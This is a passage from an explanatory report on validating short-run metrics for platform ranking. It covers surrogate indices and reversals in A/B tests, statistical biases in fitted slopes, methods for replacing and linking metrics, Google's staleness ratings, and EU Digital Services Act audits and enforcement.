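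The most detailed evidence on launch decisions comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined tests of recommendation algorithms that compared 1,098 new versions with the existing one. The researchers used an index based on the first 14 days of a metric to predict its daily average over 63 days, then compared the predicted effects with those measured over the full period. Predicted and measured effects led to the same conclusion (better, worse or inconclusive) about 95% of the time, and relying on the index would never have led to launching a version that proved significantly harmful.

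The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results were inconclusive, and a rule that classified every result as inconclusive would have agreed that often. The index identified 65% of the versions that were significantly better at 63 days, and 79% of the versions it would have launched were in this group. The published figures also conflict slightly. The index classified about 86.5% of results as inconclusive, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of versions, and agreement could be at most 92.5%.

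The comparison also favours the index because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the two figures share some chance variation. Only about 150 versions had a significant result on the index. Even if these were all independent, finding no reversals among them would be compatible with a true reversal rate of 2%.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless make a reasonable case for short tests. A team that finds only 65% of the improvements needs to run about 50% more tests to make up the loss, but shortening each test from two months to two weeks could let it run up to four times as many. This assumes that the team has enough good ideas to test and that the gains from separate changes add up.

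### Three documented reversals

The experts named three situations where reversals are more likely: changes to signals of content quality or relevance, games that charge players so aggressively that they leave, and pricing tests in which the delay between booking and stay distorts early results. The first matters most for search and recommendation, and includes Song's deliberate degradation of search results and three cases from Facebook and YouTube.

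| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends people only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent is higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook removes some quality signals from ranking for a random group | Activity is higher after one month, with about 0.4% more posts viewed | Activity is lower after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time is down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time is higher than in the holdout after three months |

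The evidence for these cases is thinner than the table suggests. The notification result comes from a 2022 post by Meta's own analytics team. Sigerson and colleagues took the other two from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises an earlier workshop and shares several authors with their paper. For Facebook's holdout, the one-month figure comes from an internal document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Neither workshop paper gives the size of the eventual loss.

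The YouTube figures come from Cristos Goodrow, quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr. Goodrow gives 0.5% as the early loss, but in YouTube's own account, described earlier, 0.5% is the gain over two and a half months. Both may be right, but the size of the eventual gain is uncertain.

Long holdouts are also hard to interpret because the product keeps changing. Over two years, Facebook presumably altered its ranking many times for everyone else. The later loss of activity may therefore be due both to improvements that the holdout group missed and to the delayed effect of the clickbait it saw in the first month.

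### Why quality signals keep appearing

Many participants in the earlier workshop had found that low-quality items attract more engagement than good ones. Adding a quality signal to the ranking therefore replaces some engaging items with less engaging ones, and activity falls at once. The benefit comes later, as people find the service more worthwhile and return more often. An invented example shows how the two effects combine:

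effect after t days = immediate effect + slow effect × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

Suppose that demoting clickbait immediately reduces activity by 0.5%, and that greater trust eventually adds 1%, half of it within 30 days. The net effect is −0.35% after a week, zero after a month and almost +0.4% after three months. The net effect can reverse only if the immediate and slow effects have opposite signs. Faster page loading pleases people both now and later, so its effect may grow but should not reverse.

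Facebook's surveys provide some evidence that engagement and quality conflict. Users judged posts with very wide reach to be "bad for the world" more often, and "good for the world" less often, than the average post. But the posts people have seen are a biased sample. If a post needs a high total of predicted engagement and quality to appear in a feed, an unengaging post appears only when its quality is high. Engagement and quality would then seem opposed even if they were unrelated among all available posts. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but report that participants felt there was often enough evidence of a real conflict.

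### Violations that ruin an index without being noticed

A team can check the index against long-run outcomes if some users in the current experiment already have them. Chen compared seven methods for doing this in eleven kinds of simulation. In the main setting, 10,000 users have joined an experiment and the long-run outcome is known for a random 20% of them.

When its conditions hold, the index is very efficient. Its typical error was 0.024, compared with 0.051 for prediction-powered inference (PPI) on the same data and 0.071 for an estimate from the known outcomes alone. Chen also simulated a four-week enrolment with outcomes that take two weeks to arrive. A valid index gave as narrow an interval after two and a half weeks as the known outcomes gave after six, whereas PPI saved only about half a week.

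Chen then let part of the new version's effect bypass the short-run metric. A test that compares the index with PPI can detect this, because PPI does not depend on the metric capturing the whole effect.

| Share of the effect that bypasses the metric | Index intervals containing the true effect | PPI intervals containing the true effect | Experiments in which the test gives a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
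| 0% | 94.8% | 95.2% | about 5% |
| 20% | 68.2% | 95.5% | 13% |
| 40% | 2.1% | 95.7% | 63% |

With 10,000 users, a bypassing share between about 9% and 37% pushed the index's coverage below 90% but triggered the test less than half the time. At a share of 20%, the index's error is about one and a half times its own standard error, so its narrow intervals miss the true value too often. But the test uses the gap between the index and the much noisier PPI estimate, and the same error is less than one standard error of that gap.

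A larger experiment shifts this range but doesn't eliminate it. With 100,000 users, the range is about 3% to 16%, because smaller errors become detectable but the index's intervals also become narrower, so a smaller error is enough to make them unreliable.

Chen found the same pattern in the Hillstrom data, a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers in which two-thirds received an email. The short-run metric was whether a customer visited the website, and the outcome was whether she bought something. The emails raised the share who visited from 10.6% to 16.7%. They also seem to have made visitors more likely to buy, since 6.4% of visitors who had received an email bought something, compared with 5.4% of those who had not.

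An index based only on visits misses the second effect. About 6.15% of all visitors bought something, so the index estimates that the emails raised the purchase rate by 6.09 × 0.0615, or 0.37 percentage points. The measured difference was 0.50 points. Chen repeatedly hid 80% of the purchases at random and tried to recover the 0.50-point difference. The index was off by 24.9% on average, and its intervals contained the measured difference only 7.2% of the time. The test gave a warning in only 11% of trials. PPI was almost unbiased, but only 3% more precise than an estimate that ignored the visits.

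The Hillstrom data cover visits and purchases from the same two weeks, so they can test whether a metric captures the whole effect, but not whether an index stays valid over time. The difference between the two groups of visitors could also be chance (p = 0.064 after adjusting for customers' characteristics). However, an advertising experiment with 14 million users showed a similar and highly significant difference. In random samples of 100,000 users from that experiment, the index's intervals were right 18% of the time and the test gave a warning 20% of the time.

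Chen recommends PPI as the main analysis and does not take a test that detects no problem as proof that the index is valid. But PPI performed poorly when purchases were very rare. It also failed when the known outcomes came from the earliest users and the new version's effect was growing over time, a problem that affected every method in the comparison. PPI's correction requires some long-run outcomes from the current experiment. Until any arrive, a team can only check the index against earlier experiments.

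A biased index may still lead to better launch decisions. Chen simulated portfolios of 200 small experiments and measured how much of the possible gain each method lost through wrong decisions. When the index had the right sign in every experiment, the surrogate index lost 40%, PPI lost 73% and using the known outcomes alone lost 84%. When the sign was misleading in a tenth of the experiments, the index's loss rose to 55%, still below PPI's 72%, but the number of harmful launches per portfolio rose from 0.2 to 3.2. The best method therefore depends on how often the sign is misleading and how much harm a bad launch can do.

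### Why small experiments mislead about the slope

A company with many past experiments might plot each one's long-run effect against its short-run effect and fit a line. Even with thousands of experiments, the slope can be wrong because chance differences between the treatment and control groups affect both results, which statisticians call correlated measurement error. Provenzano split Zalando's customers in half because of this problem.

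Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, give a general formula for the distortion. For a single short-run metric and experiments with n users in two equal groups, the slope tends towards

(C + 4c/n) / (V + 4v/n)

C is the covariance between the true short-run and long-run effects, and V is the variance of the true short-run effects. The lower-case letters stand for the same quantities among individual users. The terms with n come from chance differences between the groups, and adding more experiments of the same size does not shrink them.

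People who click more may also buy more, but making headlines more sensational, as clickbait does, can raise clicks and reduce purchases. Suppose, in standardised units, that c is 0.5, v is 1, C is −0.00001 and V is 0.000025. The true slope, C/V, is then −0.4.

| Users per experiment | Slope the company would find |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | +0.15 |
| 1 million | −0.28 |
| 10 million | −0.39 |

With 100,000 users per experiment, the company would conclude that more clicks lead to more purchases, and it would launch the changes that do the most harm. Randomly shuffling users between the groups reveals the problem, because this removes all true effects, yet the fitted slope is 0.5, the same as the slope among individual users.

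At Netflix, Bibaut and colleagues fitted such a line to 96 comparisons between versions. The slope was about 50% steeper with one million users per experiment than with 15 million. Sigerson and colleagues list several remedies, each with a drawback.

| Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Put more users in each experiment | Teams compete for the same users |
| Use only the experiments with the largest effects | The line then depends on a few unusual cases |
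| Leave out the noisiest short-run metrics | One of them may be important |
| Estimate the chance terms and subtract them | The simple version assumes that users vary in the same way in every experiment |
| Split each experiment's users at random and compare short-run effects in one part with long-run effects in the other | Each part is smaller, so its results are noisier |
| Test complete decision rules on past experiments | Shows which rule worked, but not why |

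At Netflix, subtracting the chance terms removed about 63% of the error in the covariance. Splitting users corrects the numerator of the slope formula but leaves noise in the denominator, which pulls the slope towards zero. An analyst can remove that noise too by replacing the variance of the short-run effects with the covariance between the short-run effects in the two parts.

Netflix has also used the last remedy. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), the company compared launch rules on 123 past tests, adopted a new proxy metric as a result, and has since computed that metric for 257 tests.

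None of these methods makes up for a shortage of long-run experiments. A company needs at least as many experiments as there are metrics in its index, and many companies have too few that resemble the change they want to judge. This is one reason the experts often preferred the short-run version of the long-run metric itself. They also found it hard to beat, and managers can understand why it moved.

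### How far to trust the consensus

Large platforms run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer, and they say there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time. The experts' view that reversals are rare is therefore based on long experience, but mostly with experiments that ended early.

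The long experiments are not a random sample either. Teams stop a test when a change looks clearly bad, so they rarely see an early loss turn into a gain. If Facebook had stopped its notification test when time spent fell, nobody would have seen the later gain. But teams also extend tests when they suspect that early results are misleading, which makes reversals look more common than they are. The available evidence doesn't show which bias is larger.

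The length of the comparison also matters. Netflix's comparison ended after 63 days, whereas Facebook reported its notification gain after a year and the loss in its holdout after two years. Agreement between two-week and two-month results is weak evidence about changes that slow. Short tests also over-represent very active users and miss people who don't visit during the test, although a long-run goal may depend on winning those people back.

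The long-run outcomes in these studies are mostly business measures, such as daily users, watch time and time spent. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that platforms value engagement as a means to retention. As with ShareChat's North Star, a metric that predicts retention may not show whether people are better off.

Surveys have seldom settled the matter, because ranking changes rarely affect broad measures of satisfaction or well-being enough to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that typical effects on well-being and political polarisation are below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its shift to meaningful social interactions and found no difference in general well-being between people who saw the new ranking and a six-month holdout group. If the two groups were the same size, the survey could reliably detect a difference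 of about 0.02 standard deviations, so it is fairly good evidence against a large average effect on the people who saw the new ranking. It does not rule out harm to a small group, or effects on both groups from changes in what publishers and friends posted.

Survey answers can also serve as short-run metrics. *Retentive Relevance* reports that one survey measure predicted whether people returned the next day better than engagement signals or other survey questions did. The measure is useful for improving retention, but returning the next day is neither a long-run outcome nor a measure of welfare.

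A company could measure how often its test results reverse by extending a random sample of its tests, including some that looked mildly harmful at two weeks. If one result in fifty reverses, the company would need to extend about 150 tests for a 95% chance of including at least one reversal, and each test would need enough users to measure the later effect. Asking users in both groups the same satisfaction question at the end would show whether retention and satisfaction moved together. The team could also detect an ageing index by comparing the index's errors in recent experiments with its errors in older ones of the same kind.

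## Correcting, replacing or retiring a metric

When fresh labels or a long experiment show that a metric has drifted, a team has five main options. The choice depends on how the metric's relation to its target has changed.

| Response | When it fits | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it for direction only | Its level has shifted, but it still picks the better of two similar versions | The team can't report levels or effect sizes | Someone applies it to a kind of change that reverses its sign |
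| Recalibrate it | The relation changed and then settled | New labels, now and at intervals | The relation moves again, or differs between the versions in a test |
| Add a second measure | It tracks part of the target and misses another part | Raters or surveys, and a rule for conflicts | The old metric wins every conflict |
| Replace it | It no longer tracks the target, or never did | Validation from scratch and a break in the records | The new metric has the same weakness |
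| Report it but stop optimising it | Optimisation weakened it | The team needs another objective | People keep chasing it informally |

In the example of a thousand searches, some of these options stop working when the answers on the results page change. After the answers were introduced, the share of searches that satisfied the user was 0.6 + 0.3c, where c is the clickthrough rate. If better ranking raises clickthrough from 40% to 45%, the recalibrated metric correctly rises from 72% to 73.5%. But suppose the answers improve instead, so that 70% of searches without a click satisfy the user, up from 60%. True satisfaction rises to 78%, while clickthrough stays at 40% and the recalibrated metric stays at 72%. To detect this improvement, the team needs a second measure, such as a survey after searches without a click. Using clickthrough for direction only would also fail in any test that adds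 or removes the answers.

Replacing a metric takes the most work and can repeat the original mistake, as when YouTube moved from views to watch time. Dropping a metric as an objective takes less work. Facebook did this when it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero but left the button in place. A metric that is no longer used to make decisions is still worth reporting, since a sudden fall in likes may reveal a broken button.

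### A human rating beside engagement

Google added a second measure, staleness, to Discover, a feed of web pages in its search app with hundreds of millions of daily users. Stale items were a major source of dissatisfaction, and many people have to see an item before click data show that it is stale. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two filters that remove such items before ranking. One compares pairs of articles and drops the older if the newer supersedes it. For example, once a baseball star has signed with a team, a report that he is weighing offers is stale. The other predicts from an item's content how its visits will spread over 30 days, and drops the item when it reaches the age by which it should have received 90% of them.

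Users can report stale items, but too few do so to compare two versions in one A/B test. Google therefore used human raters. Each week for four weeks, it sampled items that had gained or lost views in the version with the filters. Five people independently rated each item, and Google counted it as stale if at least three of them did. The measure was

change in staleness = stale share of promoted items − stale share of demoted items

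If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote of five raters is right 94% of the time. But raters who follow the same flawed guideline will make the same errors, as Bing's assessors did for "mahjong".

Google tuned each version to leave engagement unchanged, then compared the filters with a baseline that used an item's age and a drop in engagement.

| Filter | Stale among promoted items | Stale among demoted items | Difference in points |
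|---|---|---|---|
| Age and engagement rules | 4.00% | 4.10% | −0.10 ± 1.22 |
| Superseded items only | 1.68% | 5.87% | −4.19 ± 2.25 |
| Items past their useful life only | 7.90% | 11.00% | −3.10 ± 2.56 |
| Both filters | 4.33% | 11.24% | −6.91 ± 2.23 |

The last figure applies only to the items whose views changed. If the filters moved 2% of all views, the stale share of the whole feed would fall by about 0.14 percentage points.

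Google could have removed far more stale items, but ruled this out because a smaller pool of articles would have reduced engagement. This is sensible if engagement still measures what it used to. But if a team adds a second measure because engagement has drifted, requiring that engagement not fall means the team could reject a fix because of the metric it is trying to correct. Facebook had this problem with its interaction metric.

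Google also switched off both filters for a random group for two months. Compared with this group, users with the filters had a 0.16% (± 0.07) lower dismissal rate and 0.26% (± 0.18) higher positive engagement. The holdback shows that the filters did not harm engagement in that time, but it can't confirm the raters' verdicts, because it measured only behaviour.

Users' own reports are a better check on the ratings. Reports of stale items fell by 54.9% over two years, but there was no comparison group, and Google also upgraded its models and expanded the filters to new regions during that period. Many of the remaining reports concerned articles the user had already seen. Raters who judge an item without knowing the user's reading history cannot detect this, so their ratings cover only part of what users mean by "stale". The ratings cost money, but the filters saved about 8.7% of the computing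 time needed to serve the feed.

### Linking the old series to the new

Replacing a metric breaks its history. To connect the two series, the team runs both metrics on the same traffic for a while. Suppose the old metric averages 50 during this overlap and the new one averages 40. Later the new one reads 44. Then

linked value = new metric × (old average in overlap / new average in overlap)

= 44 × (50 / 40) = 55

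The linked series rises from 50 to 55, the same 10% increase as the new metric. Linking also keeps managers from seeing a false drop from 50 to 40 on the day of the switch.

Linking makes a series continuous but does not make it valid. A rise from 50 to 55 in the linked series does not show that the target rose by 10%, or that the old metric would now read 55. If surveys found 60% of users satisfied at both dates, the series has risen while satisfaction has stayed the same. And if the old metric had drifted for two years before the overlap, the data for those years are still wrong. A smooth line can hide these problems, so the chart should mark the date of the switch, and the team should keep both original series.

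The result also depends on how the old and new metrics are linked. Multiplying a new reading of 44 by the ratio of 1.25 gives 55, while adding the 10-point difference gives 54. A ratio suits a new metric that leaves out a fixed share of what the old one counted, and a difference suits a constant offset. With percentages, a ratio can produce impossible values, since a new reading of 84% would become 105%.

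Any error in the overlap affects every later value. If the overlap falls in an unusual month and the ratio comes out as 1.30, the later reading becomes 57.2. Errors also accumulate when a team changes metrics repeatedly, so three links with independent errors of 3% each leave the series uncertain by about 5%. If the ratio differs between phones and computers, the team should calculate a separate link for each, or a shift towards phones will look like a change in quality.

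Sometimes a team can't compute the old metric on the new product. It can then compute the new metric from old logs, if it kept them, or show a gap in the chart. It also needs to rescore past A/B tests with the new metric, because a factor that converts the old metric's average to the new one's may not correctly convert the differences between test groups.

### Rotating and hiding metrics

A company may try to reduce gaming by switching metrics often. Suppose a trick costs a publisher $60 and earns it $100 under one metric. If the platform alternates at random between two metrics, each vulnerable to a different trick, each trick earns $50 on average and loses money. But if AI lowers the cost to $20, both tricks become profitable. Switching also has no effect on a trick that raises both metrics, such as a headline that attracts clicks and keeps people reading in search of a missing fact. The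 company must also validate each new metric and link it to the previous one.

Secrecy can slow gaming, but producers can learn from the results what a ranking rewards. Search engines keep much of their ranking formulas secret, yet Bevendorff and colleagues found that affiliate spam kept returning after updates. Secrecy is more useful inside a company, where the people who check a metric can keep some survey questions and test cases from the team that optimises it. They need to replace these from time to time, since every launch decision based on them reveals something about what they measure.

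A company is harder to hold to account when it keeps the details of a metric from the public, as Google did with the search queries behind Google Flu Trends. A platform can reduce the conflict between accountability and spam prevention by publishing what a metric represents and how well it performed in tests, while keeping its spam-detection rules private.

Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), part of a group of 16 experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, propose another compromise in *Better Feeds*. Platforms would list everything that counts in a ranking and say which quarter of the weights each item falls into, without giving exact numbers. They argue that raw weights are hard to interpret and that companies may claim them as trade secrets. Spammers would also learn less from quartiles than from exact weights, though still enough to know which behaviour to imitate.

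### Separating optimisation from validation

If someone benefits from a number, someone else should check it too. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can face extra rules. In 2023 the adult site Stripchat reported about 31 million, after excluding 49% of its visitors on the grounds that they looked at one page and left.

The European Commission replied that the underlying count already excluded such visits, and used a figure of about 62 million. In October 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision, according to The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). Stripchat later calculated about 37 million users. The case doesn't establish the true number, but it shows that a single filter chosen by an interested party can halve the count.

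Product teams have an interest in which version of a metric is adopted, because their pay and recognition may depend on reaching a target for it. Even an honest team that tries ten equally good versions and keeps the one that scored best will, on average, overestimate that version by about 1.5 standard errors. A separate validation team can test the chosen version on new data. To be effective, that team needs its own budget for labels, a manager outside the product team, and the authority to suspend a metric's use in launch decisions.

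Validators on a separate team know less about the product and may mistake a logging change for drift, so they still need engineers to explain the records. A small company that can't afford a second team can borrow an analyst from another product and write down the test and its threshold before the labels arrive.

### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

Moehring and colleagues also want outsiders to be able to check for long-term value to users, which they define by people's considered, forward-looking preferences. They regard settings that users choose for themselves as the best evidence, followed by surveys and predictions based on surveys. They don't consider engagement alone sufficient.

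Moehring and colleagues propose requiring platforms to publish the metrics they use for long-term user value and those they use to judge product teams. They found no platform that disclosed either. They also want independent audits of the team metrics, because a company could easily publish one set and reward staff for another.

They also propose continuous holdouts of at least 12 months. Each year, the platform would freeze the product for a new random group, except for changes that prevent immediate harm without raising engagement or revenue. It would then compare retention, survey answers and measures such as well-being between this group and everyone else, and publish the totals. Because the results cover a whole year of changes, the platform would not have to reveal any single change.

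A company could make its new product look good by neglecting the old one, for instance by not retraining the models that serve the holdout group. Moehring and colleagues therefore want auditors to inspect both versions and check who is in each group.

Even a properly run holdout measures only the difference between last year's ranking and this year's. If both depend on the same drifted metric, users may be equally dissatisfied with both. Like other experiments on part of the audience, a holdout also misses changes in what producers make.

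### What EU law requires

The DSA already requires some outside checks. According to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*, the largest platforms and search engines must assess risks from their design and algorithms, including risks to fundamental rights, elections and mental health, and reduce the risks they find. They must also commission independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators, set up independent compliance bodies and offer a recommender that does not use profiling. In August 2026 the Commission extended these duties to ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine, and to Reddit and Roblox.

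None of these duties requires a platform to show that its ranking metric tracks what users value. A drifted metric therefore matters under the DSA mainly when it contributes to one of the listed risks.

The Digital Services Act requires audits at least once a year and gives auditors access to all relevant data and premises (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). But in 2026 many auditors declined to judge areas that regulators were already investigating, which left the public without an audit opinion on those areas (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Deloitte, for example, left seven risks out of its audit of the online shop Shein, including some about how Shein explains its recommender and lets users change it.

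Auditors sometimes contradict companies. The marketplace AliExpress rated its own fraud risk as very low, but its auditor found that the company had not shown that its safeguards against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough. Comparing years has become harder because Meta, TikTok, Bing and others changed their internal measures. Scoring one year with both the old and new methods would have provided an overlap for comparison.

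Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to request internal data from platforms. Only researchers approved by a regulator can get the results of a platform's own algorithm tests, a Commission representative explained in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*. Outsiders could use these results to check whether a platform's short-run metrics predict its long-run outcomes. Because the platform supplies the data, researchers have to cross-check it against other sources, such as court documents. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who took part in a pilot programme, reports that significant barriers remain in practice.

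### Enforcement in late 2026

The European Commission has begun to challenge engagement as an objective. On 6 November 2026, it announced preliminary findings that TikTok had not properly assessed or sufficiently reduced the risk that its "For You" feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called this the EU's first direct challenge to a major social platform's engagement-based recommender.

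According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*, the European Commission found that TikTok's algorithm gives viewing time priority over users' requests to see less of something. The Commission's suggested remedies include giving more weight to explicit preferences, testing the algorithm regularly and no longer using viewing time to choose videos. Retiring viewing time as an objective may go further than necessary, since predicted engagement was still useful in Meta's model of viewers' interests in Reels. Giving viewing time less weight might keep its useful information.

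TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The findings are not final, but if the Commission confirms them, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A separate investigation of Facebook and Instagram also covers personalised recommendations, and Meta disputes the allegations.

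A poor risk assessment alone can lead to a fine. The Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for this in May 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission is also evaluating the DSA and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*.

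### Confidentiality, cost and the meaning of user value

Platforms have reasons to resist wider disclosure. Moehring and colleagues accept that a team's metrics can reveal a product before its launch, and would let regulators grant exceptions. Exceptions would protect new features, but a broad one could let platforms hide the metrics that matter most. Platforms have less reason to keep the overall results of a holdout secret, because these give competitors little to copy.

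A stronger objection to long holdouts is that they require many users and extra maintenance. To detect a one-percentage-point change in a satisfaction rate of about 60%, a platform needs about 38,000 survey answers in each group, by the formula used earlier for fresh labels. If only 0.6% of people respond, it has to send more than six million invitations per group. It also has to maintain an old version for a year and keep some users on it. The largest companies can do this, but a small one would need to settle for detecting larger effects or rely on retention, which requires no survey.

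The deepest disagreement is over what counts as value. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, Jonathan Stray, a recommender researcher and member of the Knight-Georgetown group, says ranking by engagement improves long-term retention and is not always bad for users. Someone who returns for months or years is probably getting something out of the product. Moehring and colleagues point instead to regret and loss of self-control. They cite a 2024 poll in which almost half of Generation Z users regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, while far fewer regretted YouTube or Netflix. But a person can wish an app did not exist and still be better off using it while all her friends do, so this kind of regret does not show that using it is a mistake.

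Moehring and colleagues let each platform choose how to measure long-term value, which avoids imposing one definition on both a music service and a social network. But they allow daily active use as a measure, so a company could publish that figure and change nothing. Moehring and colleagues also suggest that public authorities run their own surveys of users across platforms, as regulators in Britain and Australia already do. These surveys need no company data and use the same questions for everyone, but they can't identify which metric within a ranking is at fault.
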